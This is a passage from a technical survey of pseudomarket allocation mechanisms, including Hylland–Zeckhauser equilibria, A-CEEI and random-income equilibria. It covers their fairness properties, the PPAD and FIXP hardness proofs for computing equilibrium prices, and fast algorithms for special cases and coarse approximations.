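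But the market protects ownership only approximately. Suppose α = 0.1 and a child owns a seat that costs 2 tokens. The child's budget is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, which buys a 95% chance of keeping the seat. The district can bring the loss in utility as close to zero as it likes by choosing a smaller α, but a family that was told it owned the seat may not accept any chance of losing it.

### Lotteries that cannot share a draw

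When people buy lotteries over bundles, the lotteries can be fair and feasible on average even though no joint draw can deliver them all. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova give the example of two students who occupy rooms A and B for four years. Ann has an even chance of spending all four years in A or all four in B. Ben has an even chance of the sequence A-B-A-B or B-A-B-A. Each room has one occupant on average in every year. But if Ann spends four years in one room, Ben must spend four years in the other, so he can never alternate.

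Mollner and Weyl propose computing the market as if it contained a continuum of people like the actual participants, selling lotteries over bundles in that imagined market, and accepting some clearing error when drawing the real assignment. They conjecture that, with K copies of each person and object, the error as a share of supply shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. An error of that size may be acceptable for large lecture courses, but the approach doesn't help Ann and Ben.

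Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova instead have the institution choose a single lottery over complete allocations, each of which says what everybody gets. Such a lottery resembles a public good like street lighting, since everyone has to live with the same one. Economists have long analysed public goods with Lindahl prices, under which everyone consumes the same amount but each person pays a different price. Here, each person has an income and a personal price for every complete allocation. A lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

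1. Each person likes it at least as much as any other lottery they can afford at their own prices, and no equally good lottery costs them less.
2. No other lottery would raise more revenue from all the people together.

Suppose Ann cares only about staying in one room and Ben cares only about alternating every year, and each values their preferred arrangement at 1. Ann's price is 1 for any allocation where they stay put, Ben's price is 1 for any allocation where they alternate, and all other prices are 0. If each has an income of 1/2, Ann can afford a half chance of staying put and Ben a half chance of alternating. A coin toss between the two arrangements therefore gives each of them the best lottery they can afford. It raises 1 token in total, and no allocation raises more.

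Similar prices support any efficient lottery. Such a lottery maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, so the institution can set each person's price for an allocation at their weight times their utility from it, and give them just enough income to afford the chosen lottery. Any lottery they prefer then costs more than their income. The institution must find the lottery before it can set these prices, so it can't use them to search for the lottery as it would in the Hylland–Zeckhauser market. Because incomes can differ, people may still envy each other.

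Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova therefore prove separately that an efficient and envy-free lottery exists. Their proof adjusts the weights, giving more to people who envy others, until the weights and the lottery are consistent with each other. Suppose somebody with a large weight still envies another person by more than a small amount. A chain then runs from that person to someone they envy, then to someone that person envies, and so on. The chain cannot form a loop, because passing bundles around the loop would raise the weighted total. It must therefore end at somebody who envies no one and so has a tiny weight. Somewhere along it, a person must envy someone with a far smaller weight. Swapping their bundles would raise the weighted total, which is impossible because the lottery was chosen to maximize it. Letting the permitted envy shrink to zero completes the proof.

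Every step relies on swaps being feasible, so the same bundles must be open to everyone and use the same resources no matter who receives them. A course that only some students have the prerequisites for violates the first condition.

Envy-freeness also guarantees less here than in the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, where it ensures that everyone does at least as well as with an equal chance of each object. If Ann and Ben stay put with certainty, Ben gets nothing he values, but he doesn't envy Ann, because she isn't alternating either. Few people would call this outcome fair, even though it is efficient and envy-free.

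### The forecast behind the incentive result

Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova build on this theorem in a mechanism for large markets that aims for a target chosen before anyone reports. The institution forecasts what share of people will have each possible utility function and how many objects there will be per person. The theorem then guarantees that a suitable target exists, with a set of weights that supports it. Once people report, the mechanism uses the same weights to maximise weighted total utility.

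Hylland and Zeckhauser warned that weights fixed in advance would encourage people to lie. These weights avoid the problem because the institution chooses them so that, in the expected population, nobody prefers a lottery meant for people with another utility function. In a large population, a liar therefore gains almost nothing, even if others lie too, as long as the reports as a whole still resemble the forecast.

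If the forecast is wrong, the outcome is still efficient for the reported preferences, but people may gain by lying. Even if the forecast is correct, a random group of N people may differ from it. The probability that the group's mix differs from the forecast by more than a distance η is at most 1/(Nη²), which for η = 0.05 is 4% with 10,000 people and 40% with 1,000. The theorem doesn't give a maximum acceptable η, so a college can't use it to tell whether last year's reports are a good enough guide.

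### Random budgets and a single price list

Nguyen and colleagues return to setting one price per course for all students, and make the budgets random. Students report only a ranking of bundles. For any list of prices, the computer works out what each student would buy with each budget they might draw, which gives the student a lottery over bundles. The prices form a competitive equilibrium from random incomes, or CERI, if average demand equals the number of seats for every course with a positive price and doesn't exceed it for any course with a price of zero.

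Che and Kojima's market of four people and two objects shows the difference from A-CEEI. Two people prefer A and two prefer B. Suppose each person's budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.02. If A and B both cost 1.01, each person can afford their favourite half the time and nobody buys their second choice, so average demand is one for each object. The institution then draws the budgets jointly, so that exactly one of the two people who prefer A can afford it, and likewise for B.

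A-CEEI instead finds new prices for each draw of the budgets. In this market it gives the same result as random serial dictatorship. All four people have a small chance of getting their second choice, and all would gain by trading these chances. Nguyen and colleagues use a very similar example to show that A-CEEI is not ordinally efficient.

A CERI exists whenever budgets follow continuous distributions, because a small price change then affects only the few budgets close to a threshold, so average demand changes smoothly. If everyone's budget follows the same distribution, the lotteries are envy-free for any utilities consistent with people's rankings. If the largest possible bundle has Δ courses and no budget can be more than Δ/(Δ − 1) times another, any envy after the draw disappears when one course is removed from the envied bundle.

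The institution can always carry out a CERI by a lottery over allocations in which no course exceeds its capacity by more than Δ − 1 students. With Δ = 1, no course exceeds its capacity, as in the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. At Harvard Business School, where students took five courses, the excess would be at most four students per course, regardless of the school's size. Holding back four seats in each of 50 courses uses about 4% of the seats, compared with 12% for the equivalent precaution with A-CEEI, but four seats are a third of a seminar with 12 places. The bound covers only excess students, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it doubles if the designer also wants to limit empty seats.

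They proved that every CERI is ordinally efficient and that every ordinally efficient lottery is a CERI for some budgets. This result compares a lottery with all others that are feasible on average, including some that nobody could carry out. Their other example against A-CEEI depends on such a lottery. Two people each want 100 units of a good or nothing, and only 20 units exist. A-CEEI gives them nothing, while a CERI gives each a 10% chance of 100 units. Average demand is then exactly 20, but whenever somebody won, the institution would be 80 units short. Giving them nothing is the only feasible outcome, so this example is weak evidence against A-CEEI. The example with four people is much stronger because the institution can deliver the better lotteries exactly.

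CERI's outcome also doesn't depend on how strongly people prefer one bundle to another. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, three people rank the objects identically. If they all have the same budget distribution, each gets a one-third chance of each object, as under random serial dictatorship.

Like A-CEEI, CERI with nearly equal budgets is strategy-proof in the large. Nguyen and colleagues also designed a version with stronger incentives to report truthfully. Before computing prices, it rounds the number of people who reported each ranking up to a point on a randomly placed grid, so one false report rarely changes the prices. By their formula, 3,600 people are enough for a 95% chance that nobody can affect the prices. Approximate efficiency requires far more people because the rounding distorts demand. With ten possible rankings, all equally common, and a tolerance of 10%, their proof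 guarantees it only for 64 million people or more. The true requirement may be much lower, but students choosing among bundles of courses have far more than ten possible rankings.

A-CEEI still has the advantage in total error. Its bound for Harvard allows at most 75 misplaced seats across all courses, while four extra students in each of 50 courses would make 200. Nguyen and colleagues show that, at the prices of a CERI with nearly equal budgets, some combination of budgets also meets Budish's bound, but they don't show that an institution could use only such combinations and still give everyone the right odds. They left algorithms for CERI and tests on real preferences to later work, whereas A-CEEI has working algorithms and Wharton has used it to allocate courses.

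## Proofs that equilibrium prices are hard to compute

When Katta and Sethuraman objected in 2004 that a pseudomarket requires solving a fixed-point problem, nobody knew how hard that problem was. Hylland and Zeckhauser's adaptation of Scarf's algorithm always finds approximate prices eventually, but no one had shown that it finds them quickly. Computer scientists have since proved that, in the worst case, finding accurate approximate prices is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. No one has a fast algorithm for that, where "fast" means polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

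### Search problems that always have a solution

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that equilibrium prices exist, so the only difficulty is finding them. In many other famous hard problems, the difficulty is deciding whether a solution exists. 3-SAT, for instance, is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables meets every condition in a list of logical conditions. It is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for problems like finding equilibrium prices, where a solution is guaranteed to exist.

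The standard PPAD problem is End of the Line. In a finite network of nodes and arrows, each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. One given node has an arrow going out and none coming in. The path from this node cannot loop back on itself, because the node where it rejoined would have one incoming arrow too many. The path must therefore end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or the start or end of any other path.

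A short program defines the network by computing each node's neighbours from its name. If the names are strings of 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ nodes, and a computer that followed the path at a billion nodes a second could need 40 trillion years. Scarf's algorithm also follows a path like this, which explains why it always succeeds but may take a very long time.

PPAD contains every search problem that a fast procedure can translate into End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it quickly, and a solution to the translated problem quickly gives a solution to the original. It is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

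Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would solve everything in PPAD, but a fast algorithm for PPAD is not known to solve 3-SAT. However, a fast algorithm for PPAD would break at least one of two standard assumptions in cryptography. None of the hardness proofs for pseudomarkets assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, so its refutation in October 2026 does not affect them. All of the proofs concern worst cases, and an algorithm that is slow on some markets may be fast on every market that a university runs.

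Exact equilibria need a second complexity class, FIXP, because an exact fixed point can be irrational. For example, the function 1/(1 + x) maps the numbers between 0 and 1 into the same range, and its only fixed point there is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP in 2010 to cover exact fixed points of functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Computing an exact Nash equilibrium with three players is FIXP-complete. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) note in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* that PPAD is FIXP restricted to functions that use only linear arithmetic, maximum and minimum.

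### Building circuits out of buyers

To prove that equilibrium prices are hard to compute, one takes a problem known to be PPAD-complete and designs a market whose equilibrium prices encode a solution to it. The buyers' demands must force the prices to satisfy the arithmetic relations in that problem.

Suppose a buyer values a cheap good at a and a dear one at 1, where a is less than 1, and values nothing else. The cheap good's price q is below 1 and the dear good's price p is above 1. If the cheap good gives more value per token, meaning that q is less than ap, the best lottery mixes the two and uses up both the token and the whole unit of probability. If y is the probability of the dear good, then py + q(1 − y) = 1, so y = (1 − q)/(p − q), and the buyer spends

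p(1 − q)/(p − q)

on the dear good. In the earlier example with prices of 2 and 0.1, this comes to 18/19 of a token. When the cheap good's price doubles to 0.2, it drops to 8/9. Spending on one good thus depends on the price of another, so a buyer like this can act as a wire.

Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, use such buyers to build a market out of a threshold game, a problem that Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng introduced in 2021. A threshold game is another network of nodes and arrows, and a solution gives each node a number between 0 and 1. For each node, add up the numbers at the nodes with arrows into it:

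- If the sum is clearly more than 1/2, the node's own number must be close to 0.
- If the sum is clearly less than 1/2, the node's number must be close to 1.
- If the sum is within a small tolerance of 1/2, any number will do.

When the incoming numbers are all 0 or 1, a node works as a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if every input is 0. NOR gates are enough to build any digital circuit. But the arrows may also form loops, and then there may be no solution that uses only 0s and 1s. In a ring of three nodes, each node reverses the one before it, so a 0 at the first node leads to 1 at the second, 0 at the third, and then 1 at the first, which is a contradiction. In every solution, all three numbers are close to 1/2. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2022) showed that solving threshold games is PPAD-complete even if no node has more than two arrows in and two out.

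In the market, each node becomes a low, a middle and a high kind of good. When a = 1/2, buyers who compare neighbouring kinds force the high price to be twice the middle price and four times the low price, and other buyers, who can switch to substitutes with nearly fixed prices, keep the high price within a narrow range just below 4. The bottom of the range represents 0 and the top represents 1.

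For each arrow, there is a crowd of identical wire buyers who value the sending node's low good at 1/2 and the receiving node's high good at 1. With 900 of them, the high prices run from 3.99 to about 3.997, and the formula gives the crowd's total spending:

| Number at the sending node | Price of its low good | Spending on the receiving node's high good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9975 | 3 tokens |
| 1/2 | 0.9983 | 2 tokens |
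| 1 | 0.9992 | 1 token |

The low price q is so close to 1 that a tiny rise cuts the gap 1 − q by two thirds. The receiving node's high price changes just as little, but the formula has no small gap that depends on it, so the change hardly affects the total and the signal travels in only one direction.

If the receiving node has only this one arrow coming in, the other buyers' spending balances its market when the wire buyers bring 2 tokens. If the sending node's number is 1, the wire buyers bring only 1 token. Another group of buyers must supply the missing token, which they do only when the price is at the bottom of its range, so the receiving node's number is 0. If the sending node's number is 0, the wire buyers bring 3 tokens. Some of the receiving node's usual buyers must then spend a token on a substitute, which they do only when the price reaches the top of its range, so the receiving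 node's number is 1.

The wire buyers spend the rest of their 900 tokens on the sending node's low good, and this spending also varies with the signal. Panageas and colleagues choose the supplies at the sending node to cancel this variation. Anyone who found equilibrium prices for the whole market could read off a solution to the threshold game.

### Nearly exact prices

Vazirani and Yannakakis had already proved that finding an exact HZ equilibrium is in FIXP, so it is no harder than finding an exact three-player Nash equilibrium. The exact problem does not fit in PPAD because a computer can write out solutions to PPAD problems in full, and their four-person market has irrational prices. Yonglei Yan and Zhengyang Liu later found a five-person market where every exact equilibrium has an irrational price, even though people use only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. Irrational prices alone do not make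 a market hard to solve approximately, just as √2 is irrational but easy to compute to many decimal places.

An approximate HZ equilibrium with error ε still clears the market exactly. Values run from 0 to 1, the lowest price is zero, each person spends at most 1 + ε, and each gets a utility within ε of the best they could afford with one token. The lowest price must be zero because otherwise one could use the earlier rescaling rule to move all the prices towards 1 until any overspending became negligible, without changing anyone's lottery. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD.

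*Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the matching hardness result. It proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when the error is 1/nᶜ for n people and any fixed positive c, even if each person uses at most four different values. The paper did not require people to choose the cheapest of their best lotteries, but adding that rule can only rule out solutions, so the problem remains hard.

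Their market encodes a number in the prices, p and 2 − p, of a pair of goods. Suppose two people both value the more expensive good at 1 and the cheaper one at about 0.053. A lottery that gives each good with probability 1/2 costs exactly one token, and for any p from 0 to 0.1 it is the best lottery they can afford. The pair therefore clears at every p in that range, so the rest of the market can determine p.

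Connecting the dials was harder. When Chen and colleagues tried to link two pairs with a single buyer, the buyer's demand responded about equally to both prices, so signals ran both ways, and a threshold game with two-way connections has trivial solutions. No choice of utilities for this buyer fixed this. They instead used a series of buyers who each switch abruptly from one lottery to another when a certain combination of prices crosses a threshold. The thresholds differ slightly from buyer to buyer, so the switches add up to an almost smooth signal, and the unwanted effects on the sending node cancel out.

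The resulting markets are far larger than a dormitory's. Each node needs 5m¹⁰ buyers, where m is a large constant. Even if m were only 10, that would be 50 billion buyers per node. Such markets can be used to prove a theorem about how running time grows, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that prices will be hard to compute for 500 students and 500 rooms.

Chen and colleagues also showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether the best HZ equilibrium has a total utility of at least w or at most about 99.4% of w. This matters to an institution that wants a particularly good equilibrium, since one market can have several that favour different people, as in the earlier three-person example. Finding any equilibrium is hard in the worst case, and finding one with nearly the highest possible total utility is probably harder. Chen and colleagues also found a market with the values 0, 1/2 and 1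 that has several equilibria with gaps between them. The solutions of a convex program form a set without gaps, so convex programming, a standard tool for computing market prices, would miss at least some of these equilibria.

### Allowing a fixed error

A university might accept an error that stays at 1% as the market grows. The proof by Chen and colleagues does not cover that case, because it needs errors so small that their sum over everyone is negligible. With a fixed error of 0.0001, a million people could together waste 100 tokens on objects they do not value. In the construction by Panageas and colleagues, each crowd of wire buyers sends a signal of only a few tokens, so this much waste could corrupt dozens of nodes. A proof for fixed errors has to start from a problem that is still hard when some parts of the circuit fail completely.

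The natural candidate was the generalized circuit, which Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng had used to prove that two-player Nash equilibrium is hard to approximate closely. Each node holds a number between 0 and 1, which a gate computes from at most two other nodes. Gates can supply a constant, copy a number, multiply it by a constant, add two numbers (stopping at 1), subtract one from another (stopping at 0) or compare them. The circuit may contain loops, so the numbers must be consistent around each loop. A gate works if its output is within a tolerance of the right value. For example, a gate that adds 0.7 and 0.6 must produce a number close to 1.

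Aviad Rubinstein proved that making every gate work is PPAD-complete at some fixed tolerance, and Deligkas and colleagues extended this to every tolerance below 0.1. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that the problem remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may give any output. They named this the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture after the PCP theorem, which implies that for some NP-complete problems, even satisfying nearly as many conditions as possible is hard. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture for circuits in which each node feeds at most two gates. The fraction has to be small, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which some versions of the problem have fast algorithms.

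*Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) proves that if the conjecture is true, finding an approximate HZ equilibrium is PPAD-hard at some fixed error. It also proves a version of this result without the conjecture, for approximate equilibria in which no one holds an object that has a positive price but no value to them. This restriction prevents the kind of waste that could corrupt a circuit. It seems reasonable, since even a student who makes small mistakes has no reason to spend tokens on a room they consider worthless.

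Relying on the conjecture may have been unavoidable. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies Fisher markets, in which buyers have budgets but need not buy exactly one unit in total. It shows that, for a broad class of these markets, a hardness proof for buyers who make fixed-size mistakes would also prove the conjecture.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, part of a collection of results by an internal AI model that it announced in October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Liu and colleagues point out that combining this proof with the reduction by Braverman and colleagues shows that approximate HZ equilibrium is PPAD-hard at a fixed error, without relying on the conjecture. So unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm, no family of algorithms can reach every desired accuracy in polynomial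 time, even if the running time is allowed to rise very steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

However, the fixed error may be tiny. In the construction by Panageas and colleagues, it must be below a certain multiple of 1/K², where K is the number of wire buyers per arrow. With K = 900, 1/K² is about one in 800,000. Fast algorithms exist for much larger errors, and nobody knows at what error size between these the problem becomes hard.

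### Exact prices and simpler reports

Vazirani and Yannakakis conjectured that finding an exact HZ equilibrium is FIXP-complete, and Liu and colleagues proved it in 2026. Their proof starts from three-player Nash equilibrium. In a three-player game, a player's expected payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the market has to compute these products exactly. The wires and switches in the PPAD proofs cannot do this because they only approximate the right answer, which is enough in those proofs because the threshold game allows for the error.

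Liu and colleagues first turn the game into a system of quadratic equations, and then into a network in which each link contributes a fraction with a sum of two node values in its denominator. They use small groups of these fractions to carry out the arithmetic. Each group could introduce a small error, but they bound the errors in terms of one another, and adding up the bounds shows that every error is zero. Finally, they build an HZ market in which buyers' budgets produce the fractions and market clearing balances the nodes.

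Finding the exact lotteries is just as hard even when the prices are not required. This result matters little in practice to a university, which needs each probability to only a few decimal places. It establishes how hard the exact problem is relative to other problems, whereas the PPAD results concern the approximate prices that an institution would use.

When reports are so simple that each person uses only two values, such as acceptable and unacceptable, a fast exact algorithm exists. Chen and colleagues showed that the problem is hard with four values, and they mention committees that ask members to rate papers from 0 to 4. The case of three values remained open until October 2026, when Panageas and colleagues proved that it is hard too, even if everybody uses the same three values, 0, a and 1, for any fixed fraction a between 0 and 1. The problem is PPAD-complete when the permitted error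 is a certain constant divided by the number of people. With the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture proved, it is also PPAD-hard at a fixed error.

A form that lets students mark each room as good, tolerable or bad therefore doesn't guarantee fast computation. Limiting how many rooms they can mark as good or tolerable doesn't guarantee it either, because in the hard markets each person gives a positive value to only a limited number of objects, and only a limited number of people want each object. Such forms may still be worth using because they are easier to fill in.

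The construction needs two price comparisons in a row because every utility must be 0, a or 1, whereas Chen and colleagues could tune different buyers' utilities to cancel unwanted effects. A single comparison makes one price a times the other, and at that ratio a wire buyer would be indifferent between many ways of spending the token. A second comparison makes the ratio a², so the wire buyer has a single best mixture and sends a definite signal.

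Panageas and colleagues obtained the same hardness result for people who value the first part of their share of an object at a higher rate than the rest, if three rates are possible.

### Fair and efficient lotteries without prices

An institution could look directly for an envy-free and ex ante efficient lottery, without using prices. This gives it more lotteries to choose from, such as the coin toss between the two equilibria in the earlier three-person market. One might hope that at least one of the additional lotteries is easy to find.

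Tröbst and Vazirani proved that finding any lottery that is both envy-free and efficient is PPAD-complete. According to Braverman and colleagues, the proof turns any method for finding such lotteries into one for finding HZ equilibria with very small errors. Dropping the prices removes the irrational numbers. Because the problem is in PPAD, there is always an envy-free and efficient lottery whose probabilities are fractions a computer can write out in full, even if every HZ equilibrium is irrational. But a fast algorithm for finding such a lottery would still give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

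The result covers lotteries that meet both conditions exactly. Fast algorithms exist if people may envy one another by up to a factor of about two. Braverman and colleagues ask about a case in between, where nobody may envy anyone else by more than a small fixed amount ε, and no change that leaves everyone at least as well off may raise total utility by as much as ε times the number of people. Whether finding such a lottery is PPAD-hard was an open problem when they wrote in June. The proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture provides a better starting point for a hardness proof, but somebody still has to find the reduction.

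### Approximate equilibria for courses

Othman and colleagues proved that finding the A-CEEI that Budish's theorem guarantees is PPAD-complete. Students can act as gates in this market as well. Suppose 100 students with budgets between 1 and 1 + β want courses X and Y only as a pair, and each course has 50 seats. If the two prices add up to 1 or less, all 100 students buy the pair, and each course is oversubscribed by 50. If the prices add up to more than 1 + β, nobody buys the pair, and at least one course with a positive price has 50 empty seats. When the permitted clearing error is below 50, the sum of the prices must therefore lie between 1 and 1 + β. The price of Y is then 1 minus the price of X, with an error of at most β, so the students act as a subtraction gate.

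The hardness proof for circuits like this did not need the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Every student in an A-CEEI gets their best affordable schedule, and Budish's bound limits the clearing error of the whole market, so the proof can use a market in which each group of students is larger than that bound. This forces every gate to work. The gates may still be inaccurate by up to β, but Rubinstein's hardness result for generalized circuits holds even with a fixed tolerance. Computing an A-CEEI is therefore hard even when budgets may differ by some fixed percentage.

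Relaxing the limit on budgets in another way does not make the problem easy either. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein considered a version that measures budget inequality by the Gini index. Because this index averages over all students, a few students can have budgets far from the rest, and each of them could make a gate fail. The three researchers nevertheless showed that this version is PPAD-complete if their conjecture is true, and the conjecture has since been proved.

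A school may also want a smaller clearing error than Budish's theorem guarantees, which raises the difficulty from PPAD to NP. Othman and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish markets that have an exact equilibrium from markets in which no approximate equilibrium improves on Budish's bound. Budish showed that no smaller bound holds for all markets, so markets of the second kind exist. When software finds smaller errors on real course data, it does so because of the structure of that data. A school with an unusual timetable, or whose students have unusually similar tastes, cannot count on the same result.

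## Fast algorithms: special cases, coarse approximation and Nash bargaining

The hardness proofs cover markets in which people use at least three utility values and the permitted error is small. An institution can avoid these cases by asking for simpler reports, accepting a larger error, or replacing the pseudomarket with a related rule that is easier to compute.

### Acceptable or unacceptable

Suppose people say only which objects they would accept. Everyone then wants the best chance of getting an acceptable object, so they spend their token on the cheapest acceptable objects and fill the rest of their probability with free objects. Nobody has to balance an expensive favourite against a cheap second choice, the trade-off that made demand for an object rise with its price in an earlier example.

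Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020), in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, gave a fast exact algorithm for this case:

1. If everyone can have an acceptable object at the same time, assign the objects that way and set every price to zero.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest set of people and objects such that every acceptable pairing includes a member of the set. The objects in the set are the scarce ones. Each person in the set gets an acceptable object that isn't scarce, for free.
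3. The remaining people accept only scarce objects. Start the prices of these objects at 1 and raise them together.
4. When the total price of some group of objects equals the number of tokens held by the people who accept anything in it, freeze those prices and divide the group among those people. A network-flow calculation does the dividing.
5. Keep raising the other prices until all of them are frozen, then use the leftover free objects to bring everyone's total probability up to one.

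In an example with three people, persons 1 and 2 accept only object A, person 3 accepts only object B, and nobody wants object C. Person 3 and object A together cover every acceptable pairing, so A is scarce and person 3 gets B for free. Persons 1 and 2 have two tokens between them, so the price of A rises from 1 to 2 and freezes. Each of them buys half of A and takes half of C. The final prices of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 0. The algorithm could also have picked A and B as the covering set. The price of B would then have frozen immediately at 1, and everyone would have received the same lottery as before.

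With several scarce objects, prices freeze in stages. Suppose three people accept only D, one accepts only E and one accepts both. When both prices reach 2, the two people who accept E can just afford it together, so they split it and its price freezes. The price of D keeps rising to 3, where the other three people get a third of it each. A frozen price never has to change, because the remaining people don't accept any object whose price has frozen. There are at most n freezes, and the number of arithmetic steps depends only on n.

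The algorithm works when each person assigns only two values to the items, even if those values differ from person to person. Asking people which items they find acceptable can capture information that a ranking misses. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's three-person example, suppose the first two people accept only A and the third, who values B at 80, accepts A and B. The algorithm then gives B to the third person and half of A to each of the others, the arrangement all three prefer. But the result depends on which items people mark as acceptable. If the third person also marks only A, everyone gets a third of A and the advantage is lost.

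### Diminishing returns

Under expected utility, the tenth percentage point of a room's probability is worth as much as the first, but when people share rooms over time, the tenth month may be worth less than the first. In October 2026 Panageas and colleagues extended the exact algorithm to people who value each object at a high rate up to a breakpoint and a lower rate beyond it. Each person has one pair of rates for all objects but can have a different breakpoint for each. Because a person's shares add up to one, the low rate contributes the same amount whatever they receive, so they want as much of their time as possible to fall below the breakpoints.

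Suppose three people share A, B and C for a year. Person 1 can use A all year and B for up to three months, person 2 can use only A, and person 3 can use only B. C is useless and free, and the prices of A and B rise together to 4/3 tokens for the year. At that price, person 3's token buys nine months of B, and person 1 buys the other three months for a third of a token. If the price were any higher, person 3 could buy less than nine months and person 1 still couldn't use more than three, so some of B would be left over. The price of B therefore freezes at 4/3.

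Person 1 still has two thirds of a token and nine months to fill, so the algorithm has to track both. With acceptable-or-not reports, person 1 would now be finished. The price of A rises to 5/3, and at that price person 1 buys A for two fifths of the year and person 2 buys it for three fifths. C fills the remaining time. Each round fixes at least one price, so there are again at most n rounds. The problem becomes hard with a third rate, as it does with a third value.

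### Few kinds of people or objects

A dormitory may have hundreds of rooms but only three kinds, A, B and C. If C is free, only two prices are unknown. Someone who values the three at 1, 0.2 and 0 will buy B only if it costs at most a fifth as much as A. The prices at which B costs exactly a fifth as much as A form a line in the plane of possible prices, and every other person's values give similar lines. Within each region between these lines, the objects worth buying stay the same for everyone, so a computer can check region by region whether some prices there clear the market.

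With two unknown prices, a hundred lines divide the plane of possible prices into at most 5,051 regions, but with ten unknown prices, a hundred flat surfaces can create about 19 trillion regions.

Alaei, Jalaly and Tardos (2017), in *Computing Equilibrium in Matching Markets*, used this approach to find exact equilibria when the number of kinds of object is fixed, simplifying a 2008 method by Devanur and Kannan. Their main result is for few kinds of people and many objects. There are then too many prices to search directly, so they search over people's utilities. If a person mixes a cheap object with an expensive one, their utility determines the proportions. The mixture must cost exactly one token, so the price of either object determines the price of the other. The utilities and one price per person then determine every price.

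The algorithm must also determine which people share which objects. Alaei and colleagues proved that the lotteries can be arranged so that any two people share at most five objects, and their algorithm tries every possible combination of shared objects. With n kinds of people and m objects, there are about m^(5n²) combinations. For a fixed n this is a fixed power of m, which counts as fast in theory, but with three kinds of people and ten objects there are already about 10⁴⁵. Tröbst and Vazirani call the method highly impractical even for small markets. It also assumes that everyone has a single favourite object.

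### Coarse approximation by splitting people

For unrestricted reports, the proof by Chen and colleagues makes a fast algorithm unlikely if the error must shrink as an inverse power of the market's size. *Constant Approximation for Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Yan and Liu, June 2026) gave the first fast algorithm with a fixed error for any number of values. The error is at most 1/e, about 0.37, plus an amount that the user can make as small as desired.

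The algorithm replaces each person with many copies, and each copy accepts every object that the person values at or above a certain threshold. It also makes the same number of copies of each object, solves this larger market with the two-value algorithm, and gives each person the average of their copies' lotteries.

In the earlier market, persons 1 and 2 value A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and person 3 values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. Five copies of each person are enough. The share of copies that accept only A equals the relative drop in value from A to B, which is 80% for persons 1 and 2 and 20% for person 3. The remaining copies accept A or B.

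In the larger market, six copies accept B, so the five units of B freeze at a price of 1.2. The other nine copies pay 1.8 for each of the five units of A. Averaging the copies' lotteries gives:

| | Chances of A, B, C | Utility | Best affordable utility | Utility in the exact equilibrium at prices 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | 4/9, 1/6, 7/18 | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| Person 3 | 1/9, 2/3, 2/9 | 0.644 | 0.667 | 0.8 |

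The largest shortfall from the best affordable lottery is about 0.08, well within the guarantee. Everyone also does better than under random serial dictatorship, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. But all three would prefer the exact equilibrium, so the result is not efficient.

The algorithm can do worse even in a market where everyone could have their favourite. Suppose there are four rooms and two pairs of people, and each pair values only its own two rooms. The two people in a pair have different favourites, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other room at 0.5. The algorithm sets all prices to zero but may still give each person an even chance of their pair's two rooms, which is worth 0.75 instead of 1. In Yan and Liu's larger versions of this example, which have more utility values, the loss gets close to 1/e.

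### A smaller error from weights that depend on the lottery

Later in 2026 Yan and Liu, working with Tao, reduced the error to 0.0755, again plus an arbitrarily small amount. The new algorithm gives each pair of a person and an object a weight that depends on the lotteries people receive, and it doesn't split people.

1. A person's weights rise with the value they place on an object. They rise fastest across levels of utility that the person's lottery rarely reaches. The average weight over the person's own lottery is always one.
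2. The algorithm searches for an assignment that has the highest possible total weight when the weights are held at the values this same assignment produces. Mathematicians call this condition a variational inequality. The search is fast because giving someone more of an object tends to lower its weight, much as diminishing returns would.
3. Finding the assignment with the highest total weight is a linear program, and its dual, a companion program, supplies prices. At these prices, each person has a chance only of objects for which their weight minus the price is as high as possible.

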